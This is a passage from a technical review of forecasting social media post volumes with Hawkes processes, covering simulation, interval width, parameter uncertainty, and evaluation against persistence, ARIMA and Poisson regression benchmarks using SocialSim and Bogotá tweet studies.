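Simulating hourly counts doesn't require thinning. The program draws the next hour's count from the fitted distribution, usually a negative binomial, puts it into the recursion as if it had been observed, and moves on to the following hour.

A single path shows only one possible day, so the forecaster needs many. The mean of 1,000 paths in the example is accurate to about 1.3 posts. Probabilities are harder to estimate precisely. If the true chance of landing in some range is 20%, the share of 1,000 paths that land there will typically be off by 1.3 percentage points. An event with a 1% chance will occur in about 10 of those paths, give or take 3. The top of a 95% interval from 500 paths depends on the dozen highest, so it is worth running 10,000 when the program is fast enough.

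O'Brien and colleagues compute the distribution of the future count without simulation. They write it as a generating function, a single formula that encodes the probability of every possible count, and recover the probabilities numerically with a Fourier transform. Their 95% intervals matched those from a million simulated histories for both an exponential and a power-law kernel. The method is an attractive alternative for a forecaster who needs only the total over one window, but it doesn't give the timing of peaks.

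### How wide the forecast should be

The first section gave the rule that, over long windows, the variance of the count is 1/(1 − n)² times its mean. This rule follows from the distribution of family sizes. The count over a long window is the sum of the sizes of a Poisson number of families, so its variance is the expected number of families times the mean squared family size. Over h hours the expected number of families is μh, and the mean squared size is 1/(1 − n)³, so the variance is μh/(1 − n)³. Dividing this by the mean count, μh/(1 − n), gives the factor of 1/(1 − n)². At n = 0.9, the variance is 100 times the mean.

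The rule overstates the spread in shorter windows. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, show that the ratio of variance to mean in a finite window is always below its limit, because some of the correlated posts fall outside the window. Laub and colleagues give the exact variance for the exponential kernel. The table compares the rule with the exact result for a mean of 240 posts in 24 hours and b = 1.

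| Branching ratio | Variance divided by mean, long windows | Standard deviation from the long-window rule | Exact standard deviation for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson) | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 2.04 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 6.25 | 39 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 77 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 155 | 122 |

The rule is good enough for a daily total when the branching ratio is moderate, but at n = 0.9 a day is too short a window for it.

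These figures apply when the forecaster knows nothing about the day in advance. During the burst in the example, Daw and Pender's formula gives a standard deviation of 7.6 posts for the next hour and 42.5 for the next 24 hours. With a mean of 315 posts over the 24 hours, a rough 95% interval is 232 to 398, compared with 280 to 350 for a Poisson forecast with the same mean.

These rough intervals assume that the total is close to normally distributed. *Hawkes Processes* (Laub, Taimre and Pollett, 2015) gives a theorem from Hawkes's work that guarantees this for long windows, but only if the average response delay is finite. The 2011 retweet kernel doesn't meet that condition. In short windows, or with n close to 1, the distribution also has a long upper tail, so it is safer to take the interval from the simulated paths.

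The interval for a daily total should come from summing each simulated path over the day and taking the spread of those totals. Combining the hourly intervals as if the hours were independent makes the daily interval too narrow, because busy hours follow busy hours. In the example, the count for a single hour far enough ahead has a standard deviation of 4.4. With 24 independent hours, the daily total would have a standard deviation of 21, but the true figure is 37.

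### Carrying parameter uncertainty into the forecast

So far the parameters have been fixed numbers, but they are estimates. *Bayesian Estimation of the ETAS Model for Earthquake Occurrences* (2021), a study of aftershock forecasts, warns that forecasts from a single maximum-likelihood estimate are overconfident because they leave out the uncertainty in the parameters.

The remedy is to simulate each path with a different plausible set of parameters. A Bayesian fit supplies thousands of these sets. The spore study drew 1,000 for each of its 48-hour forecasts and simulated one path per set. It estimated the branching ratio at 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.74. By the long-window rule, the variance is 3.6 times the mean at the low end of that interval and 14.8 times at the high end, so the typical forecast error could differ by a factor of two. Models with marks also require drawing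 a mark for each simulated event. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026), for example, draws a size for each event, and a forecaster of posts would draw a follower count from those of past authors.

After a maximum-likelihood fit, the parameter sets usually come from a parametric bootstrap. The analyst simulates a few hundred records from the fitted model, each as long as the real one, then refits the model to each record and uses the resulting estimates. The refitting is quick for an exponential kernel and an account with 18,000 posts a year, but it may be impractical with the slower methods that work from binned counts.

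The parameters in a set must stay together because errors in μ and n largely offset each other, as the section on fitting explained. A high n usually comes with a low μ. Suppose the long-run mean is known to be 10 posts an hour, but the data are consistent with any n between 0.5 and 0.7. If the current rate is 40 posts an hour, the 24-hour forecast ranges from 300 posts (n = 0.5, μ = 5) to 340 (n = 0.7, μ = 3). If the forecaster varies n alone and holds μ at 4, the range is 256 to 409, which is far too wide.

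The spread also depends on n, with a standard deviation of 34 at n = 0.5 and 58 at n = 0.7. If 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are equally likely, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 49, compared with 42.5 when n is known to be 0.6.

The decay rate b needs the same care because, according to *Surfacing Estimation Uncertainty in the Decay Parameters of Hawkes Processes* (2021), likelihood estimates of it are noisy for the exponential kernel. With a current rate of 40 posts an hour, the 24-hour forecast is 278 posts if b is 2 and 389 if b is 0.5. The next-hour forecasts are much closer, at 31 and 37 posts, so a model with the wrong decay rate can still pass every short-horizon test.

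### Covariates that lie in the future

With a background rate that changes from hour to hour, the forecaster can step through the hours one at a time. Let E be the part of the intensity that comes from earlier posts at the start of an hour, μ the background rate during that hour, and k = b(1 − n). The expected count for the hour is

μ + cE + (1 − c) nμ/(1 − n), where c = (1 − e^(−k))/k,

and at the end of the hour E has become

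e^(−k) E + (1 − e^(−k)) nμ/(1 − n).

In the example, c is 0.824, and the first hour gives 4 + 0.824 × 36 + 0.176 × 6 = 34.7, as before. The calculation for the next hour uses the new E and that hour's background rate.

Suppose a football match will raise the background rate from 4 to 12 posts per hour for two hours. That adds 16 spontaneous posts, or about 40 posts including the responses they trigger. If the match takes place in the middle of the forecast day, nearly all 40 fall within that day. If it takes up the last two hours, only about 23 do, and the rest belong in the next day's forecast.

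If an event may not happen, the forecast should use the mixture from the section on covariates. For a protest with a 30% chance of happening, about 30% of the simulated paths include it. The program has to draw once per path whether the protest happens, because separate draws for each hour would average out and remove most of the uncertainty about the protest. If the protest would triple the background rate all day, the mean number of spontaneous posts is 154 either way, but the standard deviation from the protest alone is 88 with one draw per path and 18 with hourly draws.

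The same applies to weather. If a weather service publishes a set of alternative forecasts, each path can use one of them from start to finish, so a wet morning is paired with the wet afternoon from the same forecast.

### Updating as posts arrive

With an exponential kernel, the forecaster can update λ(T) from its last value and the times of any posts since then, then reapply the formulas or rerun the simulated paths.

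Suppose the first hour of the example brings 50 posts, evenly spread, instead of the expected 35. The intensity is then 36 instead of 30. The forecast for the other 23 hours rises from 280 to 295, so the forecast for the whole day rises from 315 to about 345. Half of that increase is the 15 extra posts already observed, and the other half is the responses they should still draw.

The forecast's spread narrows slowly at first. For an account posting at its usual rate of 10 posts an hour, the standard deviation of the number of posts still to come is 37 with a day left, 24 with twelve hours left and 15 with six hours left. For a bettor choosing among ranges of 20 posts, the most likely range therefore has only about a 20% chance of being correct a day before the deadline, and about a 50% chance six hours before.

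The parameters need updating less often than the intensity. One more day of data barely changes a fit on several months of posts, so refitting once a week is usually enough. In the spore study, each forecast used parameters fitted to the previous season plus the current season up to the start of the forecast window. But news about covariates can arrive at any moment. If the organisers call off a march, the forecaster should rerun the paths at once with the protest covariate set to zero.

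## Testing against persistence and ARIMA forecasts

Whether a 15% error in forecasting a day's total posts is good depends on how close a forecaster could have come without a model. A fair test therefore compares the Hawkes model with simple benchmarks on the same dates, using the same information.

### Forecast dates in time order

To reproduce the conditions a forecaster would have faced, the analyst picks a past date, fits the model to the data available then, and records the forecast error, then moves the date forward and repeats. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail sales forecasts, calls this rolling-origin evaluation and prefers it to a single test period, which may fall in an unusual week.

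*Parametric estimation of Hawkes processes based on ordinary least squares* (2026) applies the procedure to share trading. From 1:00 pm to 3:30 pm, it repeatedly refits a Hawkes model to the previous two hours of trades and forecasts the number of trades in the next one, five or ten minutes. Each afternoon has 150 one-minute forecasts but only 15 ten-minute forecasts.

Weekly forecasts of posting volume take much longer to test. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, recommends that each test period be as long as the forecast horizon, and that test periods for hourly data cover at least a month in total, even when the horizon is short. Four weeks allow only four non-overlapping weekly forecasts. Starting a new forecast every day raises the number to 22, but neighbouring forecasts share six of their seven days, so they provide far less information than 22 separate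 weeks would.

Information from after the forecast date can get into the test unnoticed. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns about smoothing or normalising a series before splitting it into training and test periods. With posting data, the same problem arises if the analyst computes the hourly shares from the whole record, or uses covariate values that nobody knew at the forecast date. Keyword lists can also leak future information. Ng, Mubang and colleagues (2022) used Venezuelan data from a search that included "#23Feb" and "Venezuela Aid Live", which both refer to events in the test week, when the opposition tried to bring aid into the country. People had begun using the terms before that week, but a forecaster choosing keywords in early January would not have thought of them.

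### Persistence and ARIMA

A persistence forecast for the coming week repeats the last 168 hours, hour by hour. It takes almost no computation and includes the daily and weekly rhythms. When the posting level changes, it catches up within a week. If Musk's weekly total jumps from 230 to 350 and stays there, the persistence forecast is 120 posts too low for one week, while an average over the last 26 weeks stays too low for months.

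Persistence also repeats last week's random variation, which adds to its error. In the running example, a week has 1,680 posts on average with a standard deviation of about 102. A forecaster who knew the average would typically miss by about 102 posts. Persistence would typically miss by about 145, because both last week's total and next week's vary around the average. A burst also causes two errors, one when it arrives unforecast and another a week later when the forecast repeats it.

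For a one-day forecast, the analyst can repeat the post count from either yesterday or the same day last week. Repeating yesterday's count uses fresher data but misses the change between weekdays and weekends. If a topic gets 100 posts each weekday and 60 each Saturday and Sunday, this forecast is off by 40 every Saturday and Monday. It is worth running both and comparing the Hawkes model with the more accurate one.

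ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is the standard statistical benchmark. It forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of the last p values and the last q forecast errors. The analyst can first difference the series d times, each time replacing it with its hour-to-hour changes. Long forecasts return to the long-run mean when d = 0, settle near the recent level when d = 1, and tend to extend the latest trend in a straight line when d = 2.

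ARIMA is a closer relative of the Hawkes model than it looks. The discrete Hawkes example from the section on fitting (c = 2, a = 0.5, b = 0.3) can be written as

Nₜ = 2 + 0.8Nₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 0.5eₜ₋₁,

where eₜ is the forecast error in hour t. This is an ARIMA model with p = 1, d = 0 and q = 1. The two therefore give the same average forecast, although the Hawkes model also gives a realistic distribution of counts around it. As with count regressions, any large gap between their point forecasts must come from other choices, such as the lags, the differencing, the fitting or the way the analyst turned the model into a forecast.

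### Errors of a point forecast

Suppose a topic gets 10, 10, 40 and 10 posts in four successive hours. Here are three possible forecasts and four measures of their error.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Total-volume error | Time-warping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 43% | 30 |
| 17.5 in every hour | 11.3 | 13.0 | 0% | 45 |
| 10, 40, 10, 10 | 15.0 | 21.2 | 0% | 0 |

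The mean absolute error is the average size of the hourly miss. It is lowest when the forecast is the median of the possible counts, so it favours forecasts that ignore bursts. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, so one miss of 30 counts as much as nine misses of 10. RMSE is lowest when the forecast is the mean of the possible counts.

Total-volume error, which many papers call absolute percentage error (APE), compares only the totals, so an hourly forecast can be badly wrong and still have an error of 0%. Dynamic time warping matches each hour in one series to one or more hours in the other, in order, and uses the matching with the smallest total difference. A forecast that is correct except for placing a burst an hour early can therefore have a distance of zero. This suits someone who wants to know that a burst is coming but not exactly when.

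The accuracy measure should match how the forecast will be used. Someone betting on weekly totals needs an accurate total, while someone scheduling moderators needs accurate hourly counts. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting practice, warns that researchers can exaggerate a new method's benefit by their choice of measure, competing methods or test data. An analyst should therefore choose the main measure before looking at the results.

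Squared error is appropriate when the forecast is an expected count. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) recommends "consistent" scoring functions, whose average is lowest when the forecaster reports the true expected count. Squared error has this property, unlike absolute error. But *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) notes that blurred forecasts can do well on squared error while missing the extremes.

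### Scores for probabilities

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a whole forecast distribution with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ [F(y) − 1(y ≥ x)]² dy.

Here x is the actual count, F(y) is the forecast probability of a count of y or less, and 1(y ≥ x) is 1 when y ≥ x and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score is proper, meaning forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probabilities they believe.

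With simulated paths, the score is the average distance between the simulated totals and the actual total, minus half the average distance between two simulated totals picked at random with replacement. If three paths give 200, 240 and 280 posts and the actual total is 260, the average distance to the actual total is 33.3. The average distance between two random picks is 35.6, so the score is 33.3 − 17.8 = 15.5.

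For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, as *ChaosBench* (2024), a climate prediction benchmark, points out. The CRPS therefore puts persistence and a full Hawkes distribution on the same scale. The table gives the expected scores for a daily total in the running example, assuming the totals are normally distributed with a mean of 240 and a standard deviation of 38.

| Forecast of the daily total | Expected CRPS |
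|---|---|
| The correct distribution | 21 |
| The correct mean with a Poisson spread | 24 |
| The correct mean as a single number | 30 |
| One simulated path, or yesterday's total | 43 |

The Poisson forecast loses little here, even though its spread is less than half the correct one. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, penalizes the Poisson forecast much more. In the same example, the correct distribution gives the actual outcome about five times as much probability as the Poisson forecast does, on a geometric average over days. This comparison is more relevant to someone betting on ranges of 20 posts.

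Scores from busy and quiet topics aren't comparable, so analysts usually divide by a benchmark's score. Meagher and Friel report 1 − CRPS/CRPS₀, where CRPS₀ is the benchmark's score, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. An analyst can use persistence's past errors to give it a distribution too. If it missed by −30, +12 and +45 posts in earlier weeks, the analyst adds each miss to last week's total and treats the results as possible outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) builds distributions from point forecasts in similar ways.

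A small difference between two models' average scores may be due to chance. *A Semiparametric Discrete Hawkes Model with a Collapsed Gaussian-Process Prior* (2025) checks this with a Diebold–Mariano test, which needs scores from many dates. The test divides the average difference in scores by its standard error, adjusted for correlation between the differences at neighbouring dates.

### Thirty topic series from SocialSim

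The most direct comparison of Hawkes, persistence and ARIMA forecasts on social media comes from DARPA's SocialSim programme. *Modeling information diffusion in social media* (Iamnitchi, Hall and colleagues, 2023) describes how research teams had to simulate who would post what and when, and how DARPA tested them twice a year on data they had not seen. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with persistence, but reviewers of the resulting papers kept asking for a comparison with ARIMA. Ng, Mubang and colleagues tried to determine which benchmark was better.

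They used discussions of three political situations on both Twitter and YouTube:

| Setting | Data period | Test week | Items on Twitter | Items on YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan political crisis | 24 Dec 2018 to 28 Feb 2019 | 22 to 28 Feb 2019 | 7,986,918 | 66,788 |
| China–Pakistan Economic Corridor | 30 Mar to 4 June 2020 | 29 May to 4 June 2020 | 407,621 | 1,072 |
| Chinese projects in East Africa | 1 Feb to 7 Apr 2020 | 1 to 7 Apr 2020 | 905,018 | 3,365 |

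Annotators labelled about 11,000 texts per setting by topic, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest. The study kept the five topics from each setting on which annotators agreed most, giving 15 topics on two platforms, or 30 series. Some series are nearly empty. The Uyghur topic drew 52 YouTube videos and comments in the whole period, less than one a day, so the best hourly forecast for it is almost always close to zero.

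Each method forecast all 168 hours of the test week without using any data from that week. The methods were persistence, a Hawkes process with an exponential kernel, ARIMA, and the hour-by-hour average of the Hawkes and ARIMA forecasts. For ARIMA, Ng and colleagues tried 48 combinations of p, d and q on each series and chose the one with the lowest RMSE in the week before the test week. The search took about 12 hours per topic, compared with two minutes to fit the Hawkes model.

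They measured six kinds of error. Besides total volume, RMSE and time warping, these were:

- the symmetric percentage error, which divides each hourly miss by the average of the forecast and the actual count
- the volatility error, which is the difference between the standard deviations of the forecast and actual series
- the skewness error, which is the same comparison for skewness, a measure of how lopsided the hourly counts are

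To combine them, the study divided each method's error by the sum of all four methods' errors on the same data, so 0.25 is average and lower is better. The following results are averages of these normalised errors over the six combinations of setting and platform.

| Measure | Persistence | Hawkes–ARIMA average | Hawkes | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total volume | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| RMSE | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
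| Symmetric percentage error | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Time warping | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Volatility | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Skewness | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| All six | 0.219 | 0.233 | 0.237 | 0.311 |

Persistence performed best overall, with the lowest combined error in three of the six data sets, while each of the other methods had the lowest in one. ARIMA came last by a wide margin. But when Ng and colleagues compared RMSE series by series, ARIMA was the best method in 23 of the 30.

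ARIMA's poor overall result comes mostly from its errors on volatility and skewness. Its forecasts were often smooth or unrealistically regular, so they had the wrong spread and shape even when they were close to the actual counts on average. Volatility and skewness don't depend on timing, so a forecast with every burst on the wrong day can have no error on either.

The Hawkes model owes its third place to measures that reward a realistic-looking series, such as time warping and skewness. Those measures were reasonable for SocialSim, which aimed for realistic simulations. On total volume, RMSE and symmetric percentage error alone, persistence and the Hawkes–ARIMA average tie at 0.22, ARIMA scores 0.26 and the Hawkes model is last at 0.29. This three-measure ranking is the better guide for forecasting volume.

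ARIMA's success on RMSE also needs qualifying, because the study tuned ARIMA, but not the other methods, on that metric.

The top three methods differ only slightly, and each setting had only one test week. The 30 series are also not independent, since the same news drove several topics on both platforms at once. The evidence is equivalent to roughly three separate weeks, far too few for a Diebold–Mariano test. None of the forecasts were probabilities, so the study can't show which method a bettor should use.

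### What the Hawkes model lacked

This test used the most basic Hawkes model, with a constant background rate, no daily cycle and no covariates. A week is also a long horizon for this model. In the burst example from the section on forecasting, the burst added almost nothing after twelve hours, so for most of the 168 hours the model's average forecast is a flat line at the long-run mean. The persistence forecast repeats the daily cycle from past data.

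The forecast also seems to have been a single simulated path. Ng and colleagues describe the model's output as a list of future timestamps, which they grouped by hour, and they don't mention averaging over several runs. They also call the Hawkes forecasts "very agitated", whereas the average of many paths from a model with a constant background would be smooth.

A single simulated path has a higher expected squared error than the average of many paths. Suppose the model is exactly right and the count in some hour has variance σ². Forecasting the mean then gives an expected squared error of σ². A single path gives 2σ², because the path and the real count vary independently around the mean. The average of M paths gives (1 + 1/M)σ², so averaging ten paths comes within 10% of the best possible squared error, and averaging a hundred comes within 1%. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost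 with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) confirmed this for a machine-learning climate model. Five days ahead, the RMSE of single runs was between 1.33 and 1.35 times that of the average of nine runs, and the formula gives 1.34.

The running example shows how much these choices matter. Its hourly counts have a standard deviation of about 5.1 posts. Suppose the expected volume also follows a daily wave between 2 and 18 posts an hour. The typical errors for hours several days ahead are then roughly as follows.

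| Forecast | RMSE, posts an hour |
|---|---|
| Hawkes model with the daily cycle, averaged over many paths | 5.1 |
| Persistence | 7.3 |
| Hawkes model without the cycle, averaged over many paths | 7.6 |
| Hawkes model without the cycle, one path | 9.2 |

The Hawkes model comfortably beats persistence in some rows and loses to it in others, depending on how the analyst specifies and uses it, even though the same process generates the data in every row. The study by Ng and colleagues corresponds to the last row. By contrast, the spore study, *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology*, summarised its simulated paths by their median and a 95% band.

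But using one path can't explain everything. In the Venezuelan Twitter data, the Hawkes forecast had an RMSE of 24,015 posts an hour, and its standard deviation differed from that of the real series by 17,836. The forecast almost certainly varied less than the real series, because the test week contained the violent standoffs over aid. If its fluctuations were unrelated to the real ones, they account for at most about 5% of the squared error, so averaging paths would have barely helped. In the East African Twitter data, the two standard deviations were much closer, so averaging could have helped substantially.

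A larger problem was that the forecast totals were far off. On the Twitter data about the China–Pakistan corridor, ARIMA's total was 271% too high, the Hawkes total was off by 76%, and the average of the two was off by 97%. The Hawkes total must have been too low, since (271 − 76)/2 ≈ 97, so the model forecast about one post for every four that people wrote. Persistence missed the total by 0.64%.

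The likely reason is that the topics had grown. The training period ended a week before the test week began. Persistence copied the week in between, but Ng and colleagues don't mention refitting the model to it. A flat line near the training period's average would then be too low. Re-estimating the level from the latest weeks, as the section on data suggested, would probably have removed much of this error. ARIMA's forecasts were instead too high. For three of the five topics, including the largest, the tuning had selected d = 2, which can extend a recent rise far into the future.

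A Hawkes process with a constant background rate has also forecast poorly outside social media. *Forecasting MBTA Transit Dynamics* (2025) fitted one to delays on Boston's public transport and found a branching ratio of 0.90. The RMSE of its daily forecasts was 137, which is larger than the average of about 108 delays a day implied by the fitted parameters. A tuned moving average, which follows changes in the typical number of delays, did better.

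### Other weeks and shorter horizons

A year earlier, part of the same group ran a similar comparison with three consecutive test weeks instead of one. In *Social-Media Activity Forecasting with Exogenous Information Signals*, Ng, Horawalavithana and Iamnitchi (2021) forecast daily counts for 18 Venezuelan topics and 12 topics about the China–Pakistan corridor. The table shows each method's RMSE, averaged over topics and weeks.

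| Data | Persistence | ARIMA | Hawkes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Twitter | 44,246 | 28,109 | 26,912 |
| Venezuela, YouTube | 187 | 198 | 242 |
| China–Pakistan, Twitter | 10,096 | 4,122 | 3,085 |
| China–Pakistan, YouTube | 144 | 122 | 158 |

On daily counts, the Hawkes model was the best of the three on Twitter and the worst on YouTube. It also had the best average rank across Twitter topics, so the Twitter result doesn't depend on a few huge topics. The model has no daily cycle, which doesn't matter for daily counts, and this may partly explain why it did better.

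Persistence had an average total-volume error of 825% on the China–Pakistan Twitter data in the 2021 study, compared with 0.64% for the single test week in the 2022 study. Part of the gap comes from the calculation, since the 2021 study averaged percentage errors over topics, including small ones, while the 2022 study pooled the topics. The test weeks also differed. On the China–India border dispute, persistence had an RMSE of 63,761 shares a day and ARIMA had 1,596, probably because persistence repeated a burst that had ended. A benchmark's accuracy can change greatly from one month to the next, so a single test week is weak evidence of how well persistence or ARIMA forecasts.

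Which simple method does best also depends on which ones are compared. *Simulating User-Level Twitter Activity with XGBoost and Probabilistic Hybrid Models* (2022), another SocialSim study of the China–Pakistan data, tested five simple methods and found that ARMA, which is ARIMA without the differencing, did best, ahead of persistence and full ARIMA. The study's learned model beat ARMA on most measures.

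Ng, Mubang and colleagues also tested one-day forecasts for each of the seven test days, but only with persistence and ARIMA. Persistence, which here repeated the previous 24 hours, beat ARIMA in 66 of 90 comparisons on Twitter and 68 of 90 on YouTube, covering 15 topics and six measures on each platform. In the week-long forecasts, persistence beat ARIMA in only slightly more than half of the comparisons on Twitter and 59% on YouTube. ARIMA still had the lower RMSE in the one-day forecasts for 10 of 15 Twitter topics and 14 of 15 YouTube topics.

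The one-day test did not include the Hawkes model, although that is where it should have had the best chance of beating the other forecasts. In the burst example, knowing the current rate adds 75 posts to the forecast, which is nearly a third of a normal day's total but under 5% of a normal week's. At two minutes per fit, refitting the Hawkes model to all 30 series on ten forecast dates would take about ten hours. Repeating the ARIMA search for the same series and dates, at 12 hours per search, would take about 3,600 hours on one machine, although a much smaller search would probably be enough.

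### Lessons from the programme

After the programme ended, Iamnitchi and colleagues reviewed more than four years of work and found that the number of posts on a topic is predictable one or two weeks ahead, but that predicting which user will act at what time is close to impossible. Most users in the Venezuelan and China–Pakistan data had an average weekly activity of zero, so their past activity is of very little use for predicting what they will do next.

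RMSE and mean absolute error can favor the less useful forecast. In one example, a simple autoregressive model forecast a nearly flat line for a Twitter topic linking the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, to drug trafficking. It scored better on both measures than a machine-learning model that correctly forecast a spike, but anyone watching for unusual activity would have wanted the machine-learning model.

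The group's other main conclusion was that recent news and conflict data helped in forecasting activity driven by outside events. In the 2022 study, persistence did well on the China–Pakistan and East African topics but poorly on the Venezuelan ones, where activity followed street protests, power cuts and political declarations. Models that used only past activity on the platform often gave flat forecasts and missed such peaks. With data from the previous three days, the group's models could often forecast a spike one day ahead, but their forecasts for 21 days ahead, made from older data, were flat again.

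## Comparison with regression and with learned models

Persistence and ARIMA forecasts do not use covariates. A Hawkes model with protests, matches and the hour of the day in its background rate may beat them because of this extra information, even if its self-exciting part adds nothing. Testing whether the self-exciting part improves the forecasts requires a benchmark with the same covariates but no self-excitation.

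### Poisson regression as a benchmark

Poisson regression is the usual choice. It applies the log-linear background rate from the section on specification to all posts instead of only the spontaneous ones. Standard software fits it to a year of hourly counts in seconds. The coefficients are easy to interpret. For example, a coefficient of 0.7 on a protest indicator means about twice as many posts during a protest, because e^0.7 ≈ 2.

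The regression gives the same forecast for tomorrow whether today was quiet or busy. A Hawkes model also uses the current posting rate, which helps most at short horizons. The table compares the two models' RMSE for the forecast total over a window that starts now, when a Hawkes process generates the data and both models have the correct long-run mean of 10 posts an hour. The n = 0.6 columns use the running example, and the n = 0.9 columns use a slower decay rate of 1 per hour.

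| Window | Regression, n = 0.6 | Hawkes, n = 0.6 | Regression, n = 0.9 | Hawkes, n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next hour | 5.1 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Next 6 hours | 17.6 | 17.2 | 39 | 27 |
| Next 24 hours | 37.9 | 37.7 | 122 | 108 |

In the running example, knowing the current rate reduces the forecast error by 8% for the next hour and by 0.5% for the next day. With a branching ratio of 0.9, it reduces the error by 39% for the next hour and 12% for the next day, but by only about 1% for a whole week.

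These figures average over quiet and busy moments, and the difference is larger just after a burst. In the burst example from the section on forecasting, the regression would forecast 240 posts for the next day and the Hawkes model would forecast 315.

### Security tweets in Bogotá

Pulido and Gómez ran this comparison on their 1.7 million Bogotá tweets. The background rate in their Hawkes model represents the time of day with a single indicator that separates midnight to noon from noon to midnight. The background rate is therefore the same at 4:00 as at 11:00, which is unlikely to be true of any city.

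Retweets follow the *TiDeH* formula, with a separate starting infectiousness for each tweet. A classifier scored the sentiment of each tweet from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and the formula also includes this score.

The first benchmark is a Poisson regression of all tweets, including retweets, on the same covariates. The second forecasts original tweets with the Hawkes model's background rate, then predicts the logarithm of each tweet's retweet count with a linear regression on its first-hour retweet count. The first-hour count isn't available for tweets that haven't been posted yet, and Pulido and Gómez don't explain whether the counts they used came from the training or the test period.

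The test started with 30 days of training data, added 15 days at a time, and forecast eight days each time. The table gives the average ± standard deviation across these test windows.

| Model | Mean absolute error, tweets an hour | Correlation with actual counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkes model | 31.0 ± 23.7 | 0.17 ± 0.12 |
| Poisson regression | 30.5 ± 21.4 | 0.16 ± 0.13 |
| Background rate plus linear regression for retweets | 30.2 ± 23.0 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |

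The Hawkes model had the largest error, but the models' errors differ by less than one tweet an hour, which is small compared with the variation between windows. A correlation of 0.17 is weak, corresponding to about 3% of the hour-to-hour variance. Because the test had no persistence forecast, it is also unclear whether an error of 31 tweets an hour is good.

The Hawkes model and the Poisson regression tied, as expected from the previous table. Each test window has 192 hours, and the current rate matters only for the first few. In a forecast for 1 to 10 October 2019, the Hawkes model followed the actual counts closely on the first day and then settled near the average.

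In a longer example, covering 23 November to 1 December, the forecast reproduced the daily rise and fall but generally underestimated the peaks. Some underestimation is unavoidable because the busiest hours are busy partly by chance, so their counts exceed the expected count. The half-day indicator probably made it worse by averaging busy hours with quiet ones.

The forecasting procedure may also have hurt the Hawkes model. Pulido and Gómez simulate future tweets by thinning and don't mention averaging several runs, so their forecast may contain the noise of a single simulated path. Their printed formula for future retweets also has inconsistent units, because it multiplies by the share of reactions that have arrived since the forecast began instead of the rate at which reactions arrive. If their program followed this formula, the retweet forecasts were wrong.

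### Is only the Hawkes model interpretable?

A Poisson regression can also show which covariates matter. Pulido and Gómez overlook this when, given the similar errors, they argue for their model as "the only one capable of interpreting covariates' relevance". In their derivation, the likelihood splits into separate parts for original tweets and retweets, because the data record which posts are retweets. The covariate weights affect only the part for original tweets, and the equation for them is exactly that of a Poisson regression of original tweets on the covariates.

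The benchmark that predicts retweets with linear regression uses the same background rate as the Hawkes model, so it has the same weights. The Poisson benchmark's weights describe the effect on tweets and retweets together, which makes them more useful to a planner who wants to know how much a protest raises total traffic.

The Hawkes model does add a description of retweeting, including how quickly interest fades, but its sentiment term is hard to interpret. The sentiment score multiplies the size of the daily wave in a tweet's infectiousness, not the average infectiousness. With the values that Pulido and Gómez use as an illustration, infectiousness varies over the day by 10% either side of its average for a very negative tweet and by 50% for a very positive one. Whether negative or positive tweets spread more therefore depends on the hour, so the formula can't represent the idea Pulido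 and Gómez intended, that negative tweets have more influence in general.

Interpretable weights can also be misread. In the model trained on April to September 2019, football matches had negative weights. In a log-linear model, this means fewer tweets during matches. A weight of −0.3, for example, would mean 26% fewer. Pulido and Gómez instead took the negative weights to mean that matches matter little compared with protests.

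The study also didn't test a version without the event covariates, so it doesn't show whether data on protests and matches improved the forecasts.

### Were the protest dates known in advance?

The paper doesn't state where the protest dates for the test periods came from. One of its two example forecasts starts on 23 November and rises on the 28th, when there was both a protest and a match. Pulido and Gómez attribute the rise to these two covariates, so the model must have used the date of a protest five days after the forecast began. The protest covariate covers demonstrations, marches, rallies and riots. City authorities would often know about a march five days ahead, but not about a riot.

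The October forecast missed a sharp increase on its last day. Pulido and Gómez attribute the increase to the first day of protests and write that the model probably couldn't have predicted it. Either the covariate didn't include that protest, or the model had the date but the training data contained too few protests for it to learn their effect.

If the model normally had the actual dates, all the errors in the table are probably lower than they would be in practice. The comparison between the models would still be fair because all three used the same covariates.

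### YouTube views with known promotion

A Hawkes model did beat a regression in a study of YouTube videos, where both models had a record of outside promotion. Rizoiu, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Expecting to be HIP*, introduced the Hawkes intensity process, which describes expected daily views instead of individual viewings. For day t, it gives

ξ(t) = μ s(t) + C Σ ξ(t − k)(k + c)^−(1+θ), with the sum running over earlier days.

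Here s(t) is the number of shares of the video, or tweets about it, that day, and μ is the number of views that each one brings directly. The sum adds the effect of earlier views, which fades as a power law. Two more parameters represent unrecorded promotion, one for an initial burst and one for a constant daily amount.

The sum uses the model's own expected views, not the observed ones, so an unexpected jump in views yesterday raises the forecast only if shares also jumped or the analyst refits the model.

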